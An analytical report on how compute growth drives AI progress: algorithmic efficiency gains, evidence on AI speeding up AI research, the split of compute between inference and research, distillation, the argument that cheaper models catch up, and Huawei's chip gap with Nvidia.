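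Most of the tested improvements individually saved less than half the training compute. All of them together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for everything untested, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

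The missing gains seem to come from scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at an easy accuracy target, but 29 times at a harder one that took more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the typical compute of notable models in 2023:

| Source of improvement | Gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
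| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The switch to Transformers and the better balance account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both help more at larger scale. At small scale, methods improved perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give.

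The measured annual rate of algorithmic progress can depend on how fast compute grows and which model is the baseline. If a developer trains the same modern Transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year, its efficiency appears to improve 63% a year compared with an LSTM, even though the method hasn't changed. If compute grew only 1.4 times a year, the apparent improvement would fall to about 12%. Compared with last year's Transformer, the improvement is zero in both cases. A forecaster who expects methods to keep improving threefold a year after compute slows may therefore be counting some gains that came from compute.

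Developers with little new compute might also never discover ideas that work well only in large models, because those ideas may look unremarkable in small tests. This makes small experiments a poorer substitute for large ones and supports the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two results.

However, Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, so small errors in their curves become large when extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models. Their study also explains progress in the 2010s better than progress in 2026, because it leaves out reasoning models, which by one estimate they cite were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

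### Whether AI has already sped up AI research

The best evidence against strict proportionality between AI progress and compute growth is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress had nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, this could have happened only if compute for experiments grew much faster or methods improved for some other reason.

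METR also saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or ideas would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on X that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much.

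Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two reasons why METR's estimate of the speed-up might be too high: the tests favour work that is easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusual strength to more compute and organisational investment.

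A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI that helps build its successors with faster releases and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He gave no figures. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he didn't explain how Google uses the technique or say it was the only cause.

The two statements can both be true. AI may be doing more and more of the research while ideas get harder to find, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. AI's contribution may also have grown between the period covered by the October report's data and the November interview. The October report deserves more weight because it rested on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was promoting new models.

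Other attempts to measure the effect have had problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was as good as before, AI coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output, but some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) tried to repeat its randomised trial with software developers, but many refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably excluded those who benefit from AI most.

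Together, these results make it likely that research labour has some value even without more compute. They don't show how much value it has when compute is scarce, because Anthropic and Google both kept adding chips quickly.

### Why a slowdown would take years to show

Capabilities would keep growing quickly for some time after compute growth slowed, because new models contain work that developers began much earlier. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Gemini 4's gains came largely from decisions made six or seven months before. In an earlier interview, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, he said that many of the ideas in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 went back a year or more.

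Progress in methods also takes time to slow. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, the pace of discovery depends on how much compute developers have for experiments, and they keep their existing compute when growth slows. Discovery slows only as ideas get harder to find and new compute no longer makes up for it. If compute growth fell suddenly from 3 to 1.7 times a year, the rate at which methods improve would complete half of its decline in about nine months and nine tenths in about three years. These times assume λ = 1, meaning that twice the experiments bring twice the progress. With a lower λ, the decline would take longer.

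Compute growth itself would probably slow gradually, because a company that owns its chips keeps using the old ones after its spending levels off. For the earlier example of such a company, whose computing power had grown 2.4 times a year, the model (again with λ = 1) gives:

| Time since spending stopped growing | Growth in computing power | Growth rate of the time horizon, compared with before | Doubling time, if it was 129 days |
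|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.8 times | 78% | 165 days |
| Second year | 1.6 times | 64% | 202 days |
| Third year | 1.5 times | 55% | 236 days |
| Fifth year | 1.4 times | 45% | 289 days |
| Long run | 1.4 times | 38% | 336 days |

If spending levelled off at the end of 2028, the time horizon's growth rate would fall to about half its previous value in 2031 or 2032. Training and releasing the models would delay this by several months. Developers that rent their chips would see the slowdown sooner unless rents fell.

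Outsiders might notice a slowdown even later. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the current rate. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. Unless METR or others develop much harder tests, the time horizon could grow at half its old rate for a year or more before anyone could be sure it had slowed.

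## Which ways of developing AI stay affordable, and for whom

A developer whose compute grows by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.7 a year can't expand everything at once, because larger training runs, more experiments, longer reasoning and more customers all need the same chips.

### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs account for a small share of what AI developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of that paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, to generating training data with other models, and to models OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.

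Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference that year, about a quarter of its compute spending. In 2025, inference's share was between 40% and 50%.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took up to 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 but no more than 27% a year later, although revenue rose 14-fold. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in July that AI companies were giving more of their compute to inference, which fits OpenAI's figures but not Anthropic's.

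Anthropic can afford this because it now earns almost $7 for each dollar it spends on serving customers, up from $1.14 a year earlier. But the high return also increases the revenue it gives up by doing research. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, so a dollar of computing it keeps for research could instead bring in several dollars of revenue if used for serving customers.

### When customers compete with research for chips

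According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the number of tokens that AI models process worldwide grows about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could produce with a fixed model grows only 3.4-fold. The comparison is rough because prices and model sizes also change. To close the gap, models would have to become about three times as efficient each year. If capacity grew only 1.4- to 1.7-fold a year, they would have to become six to seven times as efficient each year.

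Suppose efficiency improves only fivefold a year, so that serving customers takes twice as much compute each year. A developer starts with 40% of its compute in inference and 60% in research and training. If its total compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and inference needs grow by a factor of *d*, then after *t* years

*compute left for research = g^t − 0.4 × d^t*

The table shows how much research compute the developer has after three years, compared with the start.

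| Growth in total compute per year | If serving needs 1.5 times as much each year | If serving needs 2 times as much each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 43 times | 40 times |
| 1.7 times | 5.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.3 times | None left |

Growth in customer demand hardly affects research if a developer's total compute triples each year. But if total compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year while serving needs keep doubling, research loses 40% of its compute within two years, and in the third year customers want more compute than the developer has.

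Patel argues that a company that uses most of its chips for inference is declaring that better models are no longer worth training. A developer that still believed in better models would instead raise prices, limit use or move customers to smaller models. Anthropic has already reduced usage allowances at peak hours.

OpenAI's research also depends on investors' money. The company spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including staff, but earned $13 billion in revenue, according to TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). If investors stop covering the difference, OpenAI will have to pay for research from what it earns on inference, so it can't protect research by turning many customers away.

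### Larger pretraining runs and reinforcement learning

Slower compute growth holds back large pretraining runs more than other ways of developing AI. If a developer always gives these runs the same share of its compute, making them ten times as large takes 4.3 years when its compute grows 1.7x a year and 6.8 years when it grows 1.4x. Taking compute from other uses would be faster but would leave much less for them. Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so runs ten times as large would have taken 70%.

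Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute makes an AI's time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The resulting model also costs more to run, because under the usual scaling rule, where developers increase parameters and training data together, it has about 3.2 times as many parameters.

Reinforcement learning is cheaper to expand while it is a small part of training. If it uses 10% of a run's compute, expanding it tenfold makes the whole run only 1.9 times as large, which takes about two years at 1.4x annual growth. If it already uses half, the same expansion makes the run 5.5 times as large, which takes about five years.

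A dollar buys fewer operations in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model has to write many attempts one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and much less in reinforcement learning. The experiments needed to make reinforcement learning work also cost money. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

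### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning adds no cost until someone uses the model, when it makes each answer more expensive. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson proposed that developers can trade training compute against compute per answer, so that a model trained with twice as much compute does equally well with half as much per answer.

Suppose a model improves equally from ten times as much reasoning per query or a training run ten times as large. At OpenAI's 2024 spending, ten times as much reasoning on every query would have added about $16 billion to the cost of inference. Training runs ten times as large would have added $4.5 billion, plus about $4 billion to run the larger models. Longer reasoning is therefore cheaper if it is used for less than about half of the model's work. That threshold falls towards a quarter as spending on inference grows relative to training.

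A developer with little new compute would do best to save long reasoning for valuable problems. Agents are especially expensive to run because they have to keep a lot of earlier text in memory. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model, if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text. With 16 times as much text (128,000 tokens), output would fall by a factor of 40, to 500 million tokens a second.

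### Better methods at fixed compute

Developers can use better methods without more chips, but they need chips and researchers to find them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That would rent about 15 H100s for a year at October's price of $2.74 an hour each, or two at $20 an hour. As rents rise, hiring researchers therefore becomes a better buy relative to renting chips, until the researchers have too few chips to test their ideas.

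Developers with less compute have a strong reason to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which had much more compute, developed the modern language model and the reasoning model. Other developers can copy a method once someone has shown that it works, so developing AI this way stays affordable for them as long as somebody else pays for the original experiments.

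### Smaller and distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, and Epoch AI's comparison shows how much of R1's ability they kept. MATH is a set of competition problems. Guessing on GPQA Diamond would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
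| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

When a model is distilled into a smaller one, mathematical skill is preserved much better than scientific knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that, across a wide range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, and it would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept all of its teacher's abilities. Distilled models may also do worse on real work than on the tests their developers had in mind. But distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

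Small models can also run on chips that people already own. An opinion column in Hindustan Times reports that the company PrismML has compressed a model with 27 billion parameters to under 6 gigabytes, or less than 1.8 bits per parameter, so that it fits on an expensive phone. The column also cites a Stanford finding that a small local model can answer 88.7% of single questions in chat and reasoning. That figure doesn't measure how well such a model would work as an agent over hundreds of steps.

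This path depends least on new data-centre chips, though the memory shortage affects phones and PCs too. It can't extend the frontier by itself, because a distilled model is trained on the outputs of an existing one. If the leading developers keep their best models private, followers will have less to distil from.

### Models and chips designed together

Developers can also save compute by fitting a model to its hardware. For example, Kimi K2.6 compresses the cache that holds each conversation. This makes part of the calculation three to four times as long but greatly reduces how much the chip has to read from memory. This is worthwhile because much of a chip's arithmetic capacity is idle while a model generates text.

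Speculative decoding uses the same idle capacity. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a system's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Each of these savings can be made only once, but there is still room for more. Epoch AI's calculation matches real tests of Kimi's close predecessor if it assumes that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Using all of the memory bandwidth would therefore raise output about threefold where bandwidth is the limit. Ordinary software matters too, since one program for running models produced almost five times as many tokens as another on the same GB300 system at the same response speed.

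Making AI models run more efficiently on particular chips stays affordable when chips are scarce, and each improvement saves more money when chip-hours cost more. Developers that also design chips, as Google does, can change both the model and the hardware. Those that use other companies' chips can adapt only their models and software, and may have to repeat much of that work if they switch chips.

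### The argument that cheap models catch up

If better methods and chips are available to everyone, the most expensive models may lose their advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this will happen even if the leading developers' spending keeps growing exponentially.

Their model uses training loss, which measures how badly an AI predicts the next token of text. A lower loss is better, but it can't fall below a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For a run with *C* operations,

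*loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

Using ten times as much compute reduces the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss by 30%. For example, going from 10^26 to 10^27 operations lowers the loss only from 1.80 to 1.77.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on a training run. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader's spending also grows 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The leader pulls ahead at first, but further compute helps it less as its model's loss nears the minimum, while the meek developer's model keeps improving. The gap in loss is largest after about three years and then shrinks. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

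Small differences in loss are also hard to notice. By another of their formulas, an ideal observer needs about 13 tokens to tell which of two models predicts text better if the models' losses differ by 0.2, and about 265 tokens if they differ by 0.01.

A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%, they will seem almost equal on single questions. On a 50-step task that allows no mistakes, the first succeeds 61% of the time and the second 36%. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in a multi-step version of their model, where the leader's advantage lasts longer.

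The results differ even more when measured in time horizons. The table combines the meek-models formula with Whitfill and colleagues' finding that the time horizon grows with effective compute to the power 0.454.

| Years since the two developers started level | Leader's compute advantage | Gap in training loss | Leader's time horizon compared with the meek model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 | 5.7 times |
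| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 320 times |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 | 5,800 times |

The gap between the two developers shrinks when measured by loss but grows when measured by the ratios in the last column. Those ratios extrapolate Whitfill and colleagues' rule far beyond its data, and their flattening curve would give smaller ones. Even so, we can't conclude from the shrinking gap in loss that the gap in usefulness is shrinking too.

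Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of real models is also mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed the gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, but when they compared models by size, the gap looked constant or growing. They are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and artificial training data, which teach models more than how to imitate human text. In competitive settings, such as games, a small advantage can decide who wins.

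The meek developer does better by both measures if the leader's spending grows more slowly. If the leader's budget stops growing, its compute advantage stays constant, and so does the ratio of the two developers' time horizons. The gap in loss continues to shrink, by about 19% a year if hardware and methods keep improving at the same pace and by 5% if only hardware improves.

### The argument that expensive computing favours the best model

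Patel expects the opposite if chips are scarce and rents rise a lot. He argues that customers will then pay much more for the model that makes the best use of each chip.

Suppose a weaker model needs two chip-hours for a task and a better one needs only one. If a chip-hour costs $2, the task takes $4 of computing on the weaker model and $2 on the better one, so the better model's developer can earn $2 more per task than its rival while charging the same price. If a chip-hour costs $20, it can earn $20 more. The cost of inventing the better model is the same in both cases, so the developer can recover that cost more easily when computing is expensive.

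Patel calls this the Alchian–Allen effect, but that effect occurs when the same fixed cost, such as shipping, is added to an ordinary product and a better one, making the better one relatively cheaper. Suppose both models needed one chip-hour, and their developers charged $1 and $4 on top. At $2 a chip-hour, the better model would cost twice as much as the other ($6 versus $3). At $20 a chip-hour, it would cost only 14% more ($24 versus $21).

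In the first example, the extra cost isn't equal for the two models, because the weaker one uses twice as many chips. The better model's advantage comes from using less computing and grows in proportion to the rent. The Alchian–Allen effect applies when the better model produces better work from the same amount of computing. A developer could benefit from both the savings and the effect.

Patel's argument holds only if the best model is also the most efficient one for the task. That is plausible for difficult work, where a weaker model makes mistakes and has to start again. For easy work it is often false, and higher computing prices then favour the smaller model. If a small model can summarise a set of documents in a tenth of a chip-hour and a large one needs a full hour, the small model saves $1.80 when a chip-hour costs $2 and $18 when it costs $20.

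Both arguments could therefore hold in different parts of the market. Cheap models should do well on tasks with a clear end point, such as translation or routine questions, where extra ability soon stops being useful. The best model should keep its premium in long projects, research and competitive work. High rents would widen this divide. Large models would go to the most productive uses, as Epoch AI expects, and some current uses would disappear; Patel gives the example of AI-generated short videos. If chips became plentiful and a chip-hour cost $0.70, the premium in the first example would shrink to $0.70.

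### Who can stay at the frontier

According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first half of 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind.

If these delays stayed the same while progress slowed, followers would be closer to the leaders in ability. At today's doubling time of 129 days, followers who are one year behind have a time horizon about one seventh as long as the leaders'. If the doubling time lengthened to 336 days, as it eventually would with compute growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, their horizon would be almost half as long as the leaders'.

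However, slower progress would probably lengthen the delay for developers with much less compute than the leader. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 10 months behind. If it grows only 4.2-fold a year, that developer is 19 months behind. Slower progress therefore helps followers who mainly need time to copy a method, but not those who need more chips.

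A tenfold disadvantage in compute spending is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that better methods, copying and distillation can make up for a gap that large, though distillation might narrow it several-fold. The leading companies can also copy ideas, especially from open models, and they can run more AI systems to speed up their own research.

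A follower that copies a leader could, in principle, skip every experiment and pay only for the final run. Repeating OpenAI's $5 billion research programme would then have cost about $0.5 billion. If copying saves followers experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and MiniMax's share might also be only about 12% without its video models. So far, followers still pay for a lot of experiments.

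Frontier development is therefore likely to remain limited to companies with large revenues or rich parent companies. If rents rose as far as Patel expects, a new company without revenue could hardly outbid them for chips. If investors stopped funding growth and rents fell, a newcomer could rent more chips with the same money, but it would still have to give investors a reason to fund it.

### Developers who can get only older chips

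About 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. US export controls keep Chinese developers from buying the best chips and Chinese factories from buying the machines to make them.

Slower progress in chips would reduce the handicap of using older ones. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, then after five years a developer with new chips would get 5.4 times as much computing per dollar as a rival that could never replace its own. If it grows by a factor of 1.2 a year, the developer with new chips would get 2.5 times as much. A developer that always gets new technology four years late would be behind by a factor of 3.8 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

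Epoch AI's study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, finds that the company will stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, while Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion. The price of the Ascend 950 version with faster memory is uncertain, but if it is $20,000, half the price of a B300, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the two have equal memory bandwidth per dollar. On paper, Chinese developers are therefore at less of a disadvantage in running models, which often depends on memory bandwidth, than in training them.

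Huawei's less mature software makes the disadvantage larger in practice. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

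Older technology also raises the cost of a whole data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. That is $79,000 per H100-equivalent, about twice the cost at OpenAI's Abilene site. The Horinger site also needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 for OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

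For now, Huawei's biggest problem is how few chips it can make. It will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million, and many of its chips use foreign memory from a stockpile that is about to run out. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even a tenfold increase in memory supply through smuggling, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise that share only to 11%.

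After 2028 Huawei's memory supply should improve, and the weakness of its chips will matter more. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic in its AI chips from 2030, which would pack in more transistors without better lithography machines. Stacking large chips is hard because they are more likely to have defects. If 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work, only about 12% of 800 mm² chips would work at the same defect rate. About half of two-layer stacks of the small chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks of the large ones. Nvidia plans to stack logic two years before Huawei, with denser chips.

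In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia's output should reach nearly 100 million by 2028. If that grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, Huawei would have 4 to 9% of Nvidia's output in 2030. If Huawei then kept doubling its output every year, it would catch up around 2037 at the earliest, or around 2050 if it started from 12 million and Nvidia's output grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. A slowdown in the rest of the industry would help Huawei only if its suppliers could avoid the same limits.
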